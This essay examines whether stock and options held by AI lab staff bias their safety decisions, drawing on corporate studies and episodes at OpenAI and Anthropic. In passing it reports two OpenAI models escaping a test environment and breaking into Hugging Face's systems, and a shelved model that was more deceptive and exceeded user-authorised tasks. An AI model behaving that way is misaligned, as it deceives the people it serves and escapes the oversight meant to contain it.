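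Even then, her employer's rules may explain her silence better than her stock does. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and can otherwise publish freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expected informal social pressure to affect what he wrote.

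## Evidence from studies of other companies

Researchers have tested parts of this argument outside AI, mostly at listed American companies, which must publish what they pay their executives. The main difficulty is that companies choose whom to pay in equity. A board that wants bold decisions may grant its chief executive many options and also pick someone who enjoys risk, so the options may not be the cause of any accidents that follow. The more convincing studies therefore use differences in equity that arose for an unrelated reason, such as a vesting date fixed years earlier or a new accounting rule.

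### Options and silence about fraud

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether stock options keep ordinary employees quiet about misreporting. They studied 663 companies whose shareholders had sued over misleading accounts between 1996 and 2011. They compared each company's option grants during the alleged misreporting with its grants in other years and with grants at companies without such lawsuits. The table uses figures from a summary by Posner (2016).

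| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of company stock |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Accused, without one | 2.44% |

Accused companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. (Both of these figures are below the 2.49% average, so this comparison must use slightly different data.)

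The pattern fits the idea that options keep employees quiet, but it has other possible explanations. Misleading accounts push up the share price, and employees may be happier to take options when the stock is doing well. After a scandal, the price falls and options lose their appeal. Granting options to thousands of people is also an expensive way to silence the few who know about a fraud. The sample includes only companies that were caught or accused, so it leaves out any fraud that employees successfully kept secret.

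Call and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was circumstantial, because they could not observe why employees spoke up or stayed quiet. In a published discussion of their paper, Sloan called the evidence "puzzling in several respects".

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by varying the equity directly. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people whether they would report a fraud. The participants' options were either close to vesting or far from it, and the share price was either above or below the exercise price. When vesting was near, people were more willing to report if their options were valuable than if they were worthless. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company.

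Half of the participants who held stock options also said they would sell their stock, if they could, after discovering the fraud. Some may therefore have been willing to report it because they planned to sell first, which would be illegal. People may also behave differently in a real case, when their job is at stake. The paper is a draft marked as under substantial revision.

Restrictions on selling stock might matter as much as the amount an employee holds. Scheetz and colleagues cite *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), which found less whistleblowing among managers with unrestricted stock than among those with restricted stock. A manager who cannot sell for years has more reason to care whether the company survives a fraud.

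### Chief executives' equity and safety

*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study of 386 chief executives at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame compared the share of each executive's pay that came in stock options with the company's later product recalls. According to an article quoted in the blog post *Stock options* (2016), raising that share from 25% to 75% increased the probability of a recall by 35%. That increase would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%.

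The pay came before the recalls, so the recalls cannot have caused it, but a board that wanted an aggressive strategy could have caused both. According to NC State's summary of the study, the link between pay and recalls was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that hides a defect has fewer of them. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* instead measures how long medical device makers took to recall faulty products. Companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes took longer, especially when the defect was severe. The study compared similar companies and tested for reverse causation.

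Delaying a recall also made the eventual fall in the share price larger, so the chief executives with the most stock tended to make the decision that cost shareholders more. They may have gambled that no recall would be needed, or found it hard to believe bad news about a product that had made them rich. But a chief executive with a large stake usually also has more power, and may be slow to act because nobody can overrule her. The study doesn't separate the effect of money from the effect of control.

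Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, studied breaches of safety and labour law at 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018. They measured how much each chief executive's wealth would grow if the share price became more volatile, which depends mainly on their stock options. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so the increase amounts to about one extra violation per company every 37 years.

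To test whether the link was causal, Chircop and colleagues used FAS 123R, an accounting rule that took effect in 2005. It required companies to deduct the cost of options from their reported profits, and many then granted fewer. The researchers compared the third of companies that the rule affected most with the third it affected least, before and after the change. Violations fell more at the companies that had relied heavily on options.

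The researchers also found a stronger link at companies that had cut overheads, laid off staff or raised output per worker. Options could plausibly reduce safety in this way, but companies do not report safety spending separately, so the researchers had to estimate it from overheads in general. The main results are also only modestly significant. Other research on the same accounting rule has reached mixed conclusions. For example, a 2012 study by Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu found little evidence that companies took less risk in their investments or borrowing after they cut back on options.

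### When staff equity helps

Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, used the same accounting rule and found the opposite for ordinary employees, whose options reduced injury rates. They checked the result with an instrumental variable, which changes how many options a company grants but should not otherwise affect injuries. The effect was stronger where employees could more easily change jobs or leave the work to colleagues. Chen and colleagues conclude that options make workplaces safer by keeping staff and encouraging them to cooperate.

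Reported injuries could also fall because employees with options stop reporting hazards, but Chen and colleagues tested this explanation and ruled it out. Their study is the best evidence that staff equity can improve safety.

This is consistent with the findings about chief executives, because a chief executive can cut a safety budget without endangering herself, while the staff are the ones at risk. Injuries also reduced company performance, so employees had reason to prevent accidents to protect both their health and the value of their options. An AI company's staff would have the same two reasons to prevent an accident in their own building, but a dangerous model could do most of its harm to people elsewhere.

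Research on company performance is mixed on how much options change ordinary employees' behaviour. In *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, Hochberg and Lindsey (2010) used an instrumental variable and found that companies performed better after giving ordinary staff stronger incentives through options. The improvement was concentrated in smaller and growing companies, where one person's work can affect the share price more. According to NCEO's *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, return on assets rose at companies that granted options broadly and fell at those that granted them to fewer people.

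Aboody, Johnson and Kasznik studied companies that lowered the exercise price of existing options, which can restore their incentive after the share price falls. They found better performance when executives held the options but not when other employees did, according to Innovations Report's *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*. If options barely affect how hard ordinary staff work, they may also have little effect on what staff think about safety. Options could still encourage staff to stay quiet, though, because that takes much less effort than raising a company's profits.

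### Vesting dates and short-term choices

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examines short-term decisions and separates cause from correlation better than the other studies. It uses 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives at listed US companies, with pay data from 2006 to 2010. Executives often sell stock soon after it vests, so they should care most about the share price in the quarters when their stock vests. The vesting dates mostly follow from grants made several years earlier, so a company's prospects in a given quarter are unlikely to have determined how much stock vests then.

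When more equity was due to vest, companies invested less. A one standard deviation increase in vesting equity reduced annual growth in research and capital spending by about 0.2% of the company's assets. That is about $1.8 million a year at a company of median size, and 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in quarters when more equity was due to vest, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterward.

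Edmans and colleagues tested two innocent explanations for their result. Boards might have scheduled vesting for periods when they expected few good investments, but the result held for grants made at least two years earlier, when boards would have had difficulty predicting this. Chief executives might have been cutting waste, but their companies' other costs and sales growth did not improve. Ladika and Sautner also found that investment fell when companies brought vesting dates forward in response to the accounting rule FAS 123R.

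The main weakness is that nobody can directly observe whether the cancelled investments were good. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), a follow-up paper, acknowledges how hard it is to show that such cuts reduce a company's long-term value. The effect on safety is even less certain, because the data do not show whether a cancelled investment was a safety project or a factory.

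Stock options for ordinary employees may also encourage short-term choices. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies managed their reported profits more when these options increased. They did so by changing real activities, which can include postponing useful spending, rather than by adjusting their accounts. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it.

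Pressure from the stock market can reduce safety even without equity pay. According to the trade magazine ISHN, Caskey and Ozel found 10% to 15% more injuries at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. Managers may have cut safety spending or pushed staff harder to meet their forecasts. A listed AI company that paid everyone in cash would still have analysts' forecasts to meet.

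### How far the findings apply to AI labs

None of these studies covered AI labs. The vesting study is the most useful for a listed lab such as Anthropic, because its executives now have a daily share price and known dates when they can sell. The research on silence is more relevant to the concern about safety researchers, but it is much weaker evidence of cause.

The chief executives in the vesting study had an average of $785,000 in equity vest each quarter. OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year is $375,000 a quarter, almost half as much before adjusting for inflation, but an average employee there does not control the research budget. Dario Amodei's sale of about $280 million of stock around Anthropic's listing was more than 350 times the chief executives' quarterly average. The studies cannot show whether the effect keeps growing at that scale or levels off once someone is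 very rich.

**Different kinds of equity.** Chircop and colleagues linked violations to a chief executive's gains from a more volatile share price, but found no significant link to her gains from a higher one. The finding is therefore less relevant to Anthropic's early options, which behave almost like shares, than to new options with a high exercise price. The Notre Dame study did not examine restricted stock, and Adam Wowak has pointed out that executives who own stock lose money when a risk goes wrong. The medical device study is more relevant to Anthropic's founders because it concerns large shareholdings and decisions about whether to act on bad news.

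Staff at AI labs often receive stock in small monthly or quarterly amounts, so one vesting date rarely matters much. Tender offers and lock-up releases are closer equivalents to the vesting dates studied at other companies, since they determine when employees can sell. Anthropic published its lock-up release schedule before listing, so researchers could test whether the company brings product launches forward or holds back bad safety news just before each lock-up release. However, a single company would give them few cases to compare.

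**Staff motivated by safety.** People who joined a lab to reduce the dangers of AI may report a problem even if it costs them money, unless they think reporting it would help a less careful rival. The evidence on whistleblowing is mostly about accounting fraud, which is illegal and recognised by most people as wrong. Whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgement, so an employee can stay quiet without feeling that she is covering anything up. Equity could therefore do more to keep people quiet about AI safety than about fraud, even if those people are more principled.

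Recalls, injuries and fines happen often enough for researchers to count, but catastrophes at AI labs would be much rarer. Suppose each AI lab has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and equity raises that chance by 35%, as options did for product recalls. Over ten years, five labs would have an average of 0.5 catastrophes without the equity and 0.675 with it. No statistical study could detect that difference, although it could matter enormously. Researchers would have to study smaller events, such as shortened tests or delayed incident reports. The benefit that Chen and colleagues found may also be weaker for catastrophes, because companies can learn from frequent injuries but not from a disaster that has not happened yet.

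**Bargaining power.** Rajgopal thought employees at the bank Wells Fargo, where 5,300 people were involved in a scandal, kept silent because they feared losing their jobs (AthensCEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). Dismissal is a weaker threat to a leading AI researcher, who can find another job much more easily than a bank clerk can, though she may forfeit far more stock. Chen and colleagues think options improve safety partly by helping companies keep experienced staff, which matters more when staff can easily change jobs. At an AI lab, this would help only if the equity persuaded people who notice dangers to stay and they remained willing to report them.

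## Decisions at AI labs where employee equity was at stake

Staff and leaders at AI labs have made several decisions that could have cost them a lot of money. Such a decision is evidence of how equity affects what people decide only if it really threatened their holdings, and if loyalty, fear or ordinary business sense would not have led them to the same choice.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications". According to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI "boardroom coup" that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023), a tender offer was under way at the time. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' profit participation units (PPUs) at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times that of the previous sale.

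| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | The board dismisses Altman |
| November 18 | Some sellers stop expecting the sale to happen |
| November 20 | Microsoft says it is hiring Altman, and OpenAI's staff threaten to follow him |
| November 21 | The board agrees to reinstate Altman |
| Early December | Original end of the tender offer |
| January 5, 2024 | Extended deadline for staff to sell |
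| February 2024 | The sale is complete |

Altman's dismissal put OpenAI's share sale in doubt within a day. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. Thrive had reportedly not yet sent any money and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its next steps.

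On Monday, OpenAI employees threatened in a letter to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, Fortune (2023) reported. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. After Altman returned, plans for the sale resumed, and The Information reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. OpenAI then gave staff an extra month to decide, according to the trade publication HRKatha.

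If 770 employees had divided $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. The average for current employees would have been lower because former employees and other holders could also sell, but some longer-serving employees could expect several million dollars.

The sale alone cannot explain the letter, because many signers were not eligible to sell. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time of an earlier sale that year, so at least 370 of its 770 employees had joined since. None of those recruits could have met OpenAI's usual two-year wait. Even if every longer-serving employee was eligible and signed, about 300 signatures came from newer employees who were not.

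Recruits still had money at risk. A $2 million grant of units at a $27 billion valuation would be worth about $6.4 million at $86 billion, if OpenAI issued no new units in between. Recruits could hope to sell their units in later years, but only if the company survived.

Threatening to quit was also a good way to protect those units, because the company and the sale would survive if the board gave in. If it refused, staff could go to Microsoft, whose technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly offered them jobs that matched their pay. Matching their pay would not necessarily replace the units they already owned, so most employees would have preferred not to carry out the threat. That December, Business Insider reported that many did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

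Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that staff had come to believe the only alternatives were his immediate return and the destruction of the company. By her account, some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team or their work or didn't want to lose their jobs. She added that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others. Toner lost her board seat in the settlement, so she had reason to look for causes of the staff's reaction other than her own decision.

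In October 2025, Sutskever gave sworn testimony about that weekend for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, and he recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back.

Ilya Sutskever's change of mind shows how hard it is to separate financial motives from others. He owned the same equity when he voted to dismiss Altman on Friday and when he signed the letter calling for Altman's return on Monday. In between, it had become obvious that OpenAI might collapse. That would have destroyed both his life's work and the value of his equity, and it is impossible to tell from his signature which he was trying to save.

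Money probably made the revolt larger and more determined, but most of the staff could plausibly have signed the letter without a financial motive. They liked Altman, the board had barely explained itself, and after the first few hundred signatures it was safer to sign than to refuse.

The revolt is also weak evidence of how equity affects safety decisions, because the board had not asked staff to accept a costly safety measure. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but staff did not know that when they signed.

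The crisis is better evidence of employees' power over the board. OpenAI's outside directors held no equity and had full legal authority to choose the chief executive. Within five days, they lost the dispute to employees who had no formal say but whose departure would have left the company nearly worthless. A board that blocked a model for safety reasons could also face the threat of employees leaving if they thought the decision endangered the company.

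### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for a way to slow AI development. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, several of his cofounders at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The value of the signatories' companies depends on fast progress, so they seem to have put safety ahead of their stock.

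However, the letter did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party checking that every company complied.

A slowdown that binds every lab would cost shareholders much less than a slowdown by one lab alone. At a 10% discount rate, delaying all of a company's profits by six months would lower its value by about 5%. A lab that waited alone could also lose its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the signatories said openly that no lab was in a position to slow down alone.

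Staff also did not have to defy their employers to sign, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Two years earlier, only 11 current and former OpenAI employees had backed the right-to-warn letter, which criticised how AI companies treated their staff. The requests in the two letters differed, but the gap in support suggests that an employer's approval strongly affects whether staff sign.

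Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures by company, made on the evening of publication:

| Company | Signatures | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

If equity were the main influence, the order should be roughly the reverse, because Anthropic's staff depend far more on the value of one AI lab than Google's do. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, and that evidently outweighed any effect of their stock on whether they signed. The headcounts are rough, and if OpenAI still had only about 4,000 employees, as it did in 2025, almost 9% of its staff signed.

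Senior people signed the letter at a higher rate than others, according to Mowshowitz, and they usually own the most stock. Some critics see this as a sign that the letter served the companies' interests, either by inviting regulation that would shut out smaller rivals or by advertising how powerful their models are. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replies that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Their sincerity doesn't rule out financial influence, because people can sincerely prefer the safety policy that costs them least.

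The letter appeared while both companies were preparing to go public, about two weeks before news of OpenAI's $7 billion purchase of stock from its staff. The letter posed little risk to that purchase. *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese report on the deal by 李, cites CNBC's confirmation that OpenAI had planned the purchase in March. Staff sold at the price set in that month's funding round, so signing the letter did not lower what they received.

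An incident earlier that month probably prompted the letter. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Many employees had just seen evidence that their own industry could lose control of its models. The letter shows that owning stock did not stop them from saying so in public, but not how many of them would support a slowdown that applied only to their own company.

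### OpenAI's shelved model

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, who had signed the July letter, gave this explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

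Unlike the letter, this decision had a direct commercial cost, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and then gave up the revenue it would have brought in. The loss was limited because OpenAI could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra and released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers waited roughly four to six weeks longer for an improved model. OpenAI had also begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, a month before news of the cancellation, and there is no sign that the training stopped.

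OpenAI was private, so there was no share price from which to judge investors' views. It had finished buying stock from its staff in August, and by early September its listing had already slipped towards 2027. No pending sale was publicly known, so an employee could not have lost money on one. Employees might have worried about the eventual listing price, but a delay of a few weeks would matter little by then if the replacement sold well.

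The decision also made business sense, and an executive who cared only about the value of her stock might have cancelled the release too. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts does not want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions. Releasing such a model shortly after the Hugging Face break-in could have driven away customers and brought in regulators, and a scandal just before a listing could have cost shareholders far more than losing a month of sales.

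OpenAI has since said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. The cancellation supports that claim and shows that a failed safety test can stop a scheduled launch. A harder test of equity's influence would be deciding whether to release a model that customers loved but that endangered only people other than its customers, a week before a share sale.

### Anthropic's training delays

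Anthropic has reported at least two delays to training. It disclosed the earlier one in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) explains that Anthropic put off pretraining a new base model (the first and longest stage of training) while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model.

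The prospectus does not estimate the cost of the delay, but it warns that directors' duties to the public may conflict with the company's financial performance.

Protecting the weights benefits the public, because criminals or hostile governments could misuse a stolen model. It also benefits shareholders, because the weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets. A profit-seeking company might well accept a month's delay to protect them, so the decision is weak evidence about whether equity discourages measures that benefit only outsiders.

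Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. Dario Amodei wrote that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. He wrote that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. It is unclear whether the two delays affected the same model.

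ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, some of them senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. At the company's average staff cost of almost $1.3 million a year, 100 people cost about $130 million a year, or 0.2% of annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic loses more from the work on new models that these employees will no longer do.

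*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that current products are unaffected, so the training delay will not reduce sales for some time. Amodei also described delays that could affect revenue more directly. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

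This was the first time a listed AI lab had announced such a delay. The stock opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Each founder held about 240 million shares and gained $3.5 billion on paper that day.

Investors had other reasons to buy that Monday. Rumours circulated that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption, and Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to the rumours. The Nasdaq Composite index also rose 1.45% that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026), and Anthropic's shares had already risen the previous Friday.

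The cost of the delay cannot be estimated from the share price. At a 10% discount rate, a six-week delay to all of Anthropic's profits should have lowered the value of each share by roughly 1.2%, or $1.06. The price rose $14.57 that day, and several pieces of news arrived together, so a one-dollar effect cannot be separated from the rest of the change.

The timing made the decision easier for shareholders to accept. Anthropic had already sold its stock, so the announcement could not reduce the amount it raised. Most employees' shares were still locked up, and the next batch would not be released for two weeks. If the price had fallen 10% instead, employees would have lost money just before they could sell, and managers would have concluded that investors punish caution. Managers have now drawn the opposite conclusion, which may be wrong.

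Amodei also had reasons unrelated to the share price to announce the delay. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. Many of the company's staff care what such critics think, so the delay could help it keep people it needs.

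The same essay shows how much competition limits what one lab will do alone. Amodei proposed that every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. Its leaders' equity could explain the shorter wait, but a lab owned by a charity would face the same competitive pressure.

### Resignations and the call to leave

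Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, giving up a larger share of his potential earnings than any of these companies' leaders did. He had worked there for four months, and he told Axios that staff must stay for six before any equity vests. For illustration, if he had a $4 million grant vesting over four years, he would have received $500,000 of stock by staying two more months, until shortly before the company listed.

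Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trapped in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were.

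His choice shows that unvested equity does not keep everyone from leaving. But he still owned OpenAI stock, which may have made the loss easier to afford, and he left early, when he had put little into the job. An employee with three years of friendships at Anthropic and $20 million of unvested stock faces a much harder choice. Her situation is closer to that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

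Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who runs another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

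Marks's observation is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the equity argument. Senior employees tend to have the most stock, so if stock made people play down the danger of AI, they should be the least worried. Equity may instead affect whether employees think their own company should keep building AI. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still conclude that her company should continue, and that conclusion protects her stock. Marks himself blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

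Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, answer critics like Coxon by arguing that a safety-focused company at the frontier can show that responsible practices are possible and get other companies to adopt them. Amodei has also moved towards the critics' position, first with a September essay calling on the industry to slow down and then with the November delay.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The amount of equity Robinson held or gave up is not publicly known. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in 2024, he would keep his vested stock and could criticise the company without losing access to future sales. His departure therefore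 fits the view that secure equity makes it easier for employees to speak out, though he might have resigned under the old rules too.

On October 8, six weeks before Anthropic's listing, Yoshua Bengio called on people who care about safety to leave frontier AI companies altogether. Leaving Anthropic was unusually expensive at that time. An employee with 200,000 options at the average exercise price of $2.91, half of them vested, would have lost the other 100,000 by leaving that day. Those options were worth about $8 million at the listing price.

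Keeping the vested half could also have been difficult. If she had the common 90 days to exercise her options, she would have needed $291,000 by early January to buy the shares, plus tax on most of their value, while the lock-up still stopped her from selling most of them. A colleague who agreed with Bengio but waited a year would avoid that problem and vest more stock in the meantime. The colleague might also believe, perhaps correctly, that she was more useful inside the company.

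Bengio's critics can argue that he is asking the employees who oppose the labs from within to leave. His supporters can answer that those employees have not stopped the race, and that a company struggling to hire safety researchers might have to change. No public count shows how many people left because of his appeal. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, since employees might stay to keep their stock, to keep their influence or to protect their team.

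### Which comparisons are informative

Comparisons between labs are an unreliable guide to how equity affects safety decisions. Anthropic's staff own more concentrated stock than Google's and signed the July letter at about five times the rate, but this doesn't show that concentrated stock makes people cautious, because the companies also hire different people, face different pressures from customers and tell their staff different things about risk. No leading lab pays its researchers entirely in cash, so none can serve as a comparison without equity.

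Comparisons within one company are better, especially when a fixed date determines who can sell. Under OpenAI's two-year rule, one employee may be eligible for a tender offer while another hired a few weeks later is not, though the two probably have similar views and jobs. If employees who had only just become eligible rated a model as safer than those who narrowly missed the cutoff, the sale would be a likely cause. The November 2023 letter cannot be used for this test because almost everyone signed it. Internal risk ratings could be used, but only OpenAI has them.

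Researchers could also compare an evaluator's judgements before and after she sells most of her stock. Models change in the meantime, so they would need to ask her to assess the same test results again, or compare her with colleagues who kept their stock. They could check whether labs delay fewer models in the weeks before a funding round or tender offer. The most informative decisions would be delays that one company makes alone, at a real cost to sales, for the benefit of people who are not its customers.

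The public record contains perhaps a dozen important decisions by AI labs, and researchers would need many more to measure how equity affects a lab's caution. Suppose equity reduces the chance that a lab chooses the cautious option from 60% to 50%. Researchers would need about 390 decisions made with equity at stake and another 390 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test.

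A single episode can shift a careful reader's opinion only slightly. A reader might at first think it equally likely that equity strongly influences AI lab staff or barely affects them. If she thought a revolt like the one in November 2023 had a 90% chance of happening in the first case and a 75% chance in the second, the revolt should raise her confidence in a strong influence from 50% to about 55%.

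The known episodes are also a skewed sample. Companies have good reasons to publicise a delay they made for safety, and a letter with 700 signatures would have been impossible to hide. The public rarely learns of a delay that an evaluator proposed and her managers rejected, or of one that she considered proposing but didn't. Those are the decisions that equity would most plausibly affect.

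## Donating, refusing and redesigning equity

AI companies and their employees can weaken the link between staff wealth and the share price without waiting for proof that this link distorts decisions. Employees can donate their stock or turn it down, and companies can pay them in something other than stock. Anthropic relies mostly on donations. The company, its founders and its staff have promised to give charities stock worth roughly $250 billion at the listing price.

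### How the donation match works

Anthropic adds new shares to those its employees donate. For staff who joined by 2024, it contributes three shares for each one they give, on up to half of a grant. For later recruits, it contributes one share for each, on up to a quarter. About half of the staff take part, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

The table shows the largest matched gift an employee could make from a grant of 100,000 vested shares at the listing price of $83.

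| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she gives | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Value of the whole gift | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Value of the shares she keeps | $4.15 million | $6.2 million |

An employee can put her stock in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that manages donations. She gives up ownership permanently and can claim a tax deduction that year. Later, she recommends which charities should receive the money. The fund can sell the shares without paying capital gains tax, and no law requires it to pay out a minimum each year.

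The deduction may cover only part of a large gift. US law generally limits deductions for donated stock to 30% of the donor's income each year and lets the donor carry the excess forward for five more years. An employee with an income of $1 million a year could deduct at most $1.8 million of a $4.15 million gift.

The match costs Anthropic no cash, but the new shares dilute everyone else's stake. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the prospectus, reports that the company recorded a $541 million expense for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (October 2026) gives a figure of $660 million over six months. If that covers the first half of 2026, the expense was running at about 2.4 times the 2025 rate.

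The eventual cost will be much larger. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with $53 billion of shares, both valued at $95 a share. The average match would be 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. Anthropic would have to issue roughly 560 million shares, about 3% of the 18 billion shares counted in news reports of its valuation.

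### Why a donor may still want a high share price

Giving stock away reduces what an employee personally loses if the price falls. The early employee in the table had 100,000 shares and would have lost $415,000 in a 5% fall. After her gift, she would lose half as much, but the charities she wants to support would lose $830,000.

Whether the gift makes her care less about the share price depends on how much she values money for her charities. If a dollar for them is worth *v* dollars of her own to her, she has the same interest in the price as someone who owns 50,000 + 200,000*v* shares. This is more than her original 100,000 whenever *v* is above 0.25, so even a moderately generous employee has more reason to want a high price after the gift than before.

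For the later recruit in the table, the threshold is 0.5. Without a match, an employee who gave away half her shares would care less about their price unless she valued the charities' money at least as much as her own. The match gives charities more money, but it can also undo the gift's effect on her judgement.

It can also make leaving harder. An employee can donate only vested shares. If an early employee with 100,000 unvested shares resigned over safety, she would lose the $4.15 million she planned to keep, and her charities would lose $16.6 million. Someone who cares little about money might find the charities' loss harder to accept.

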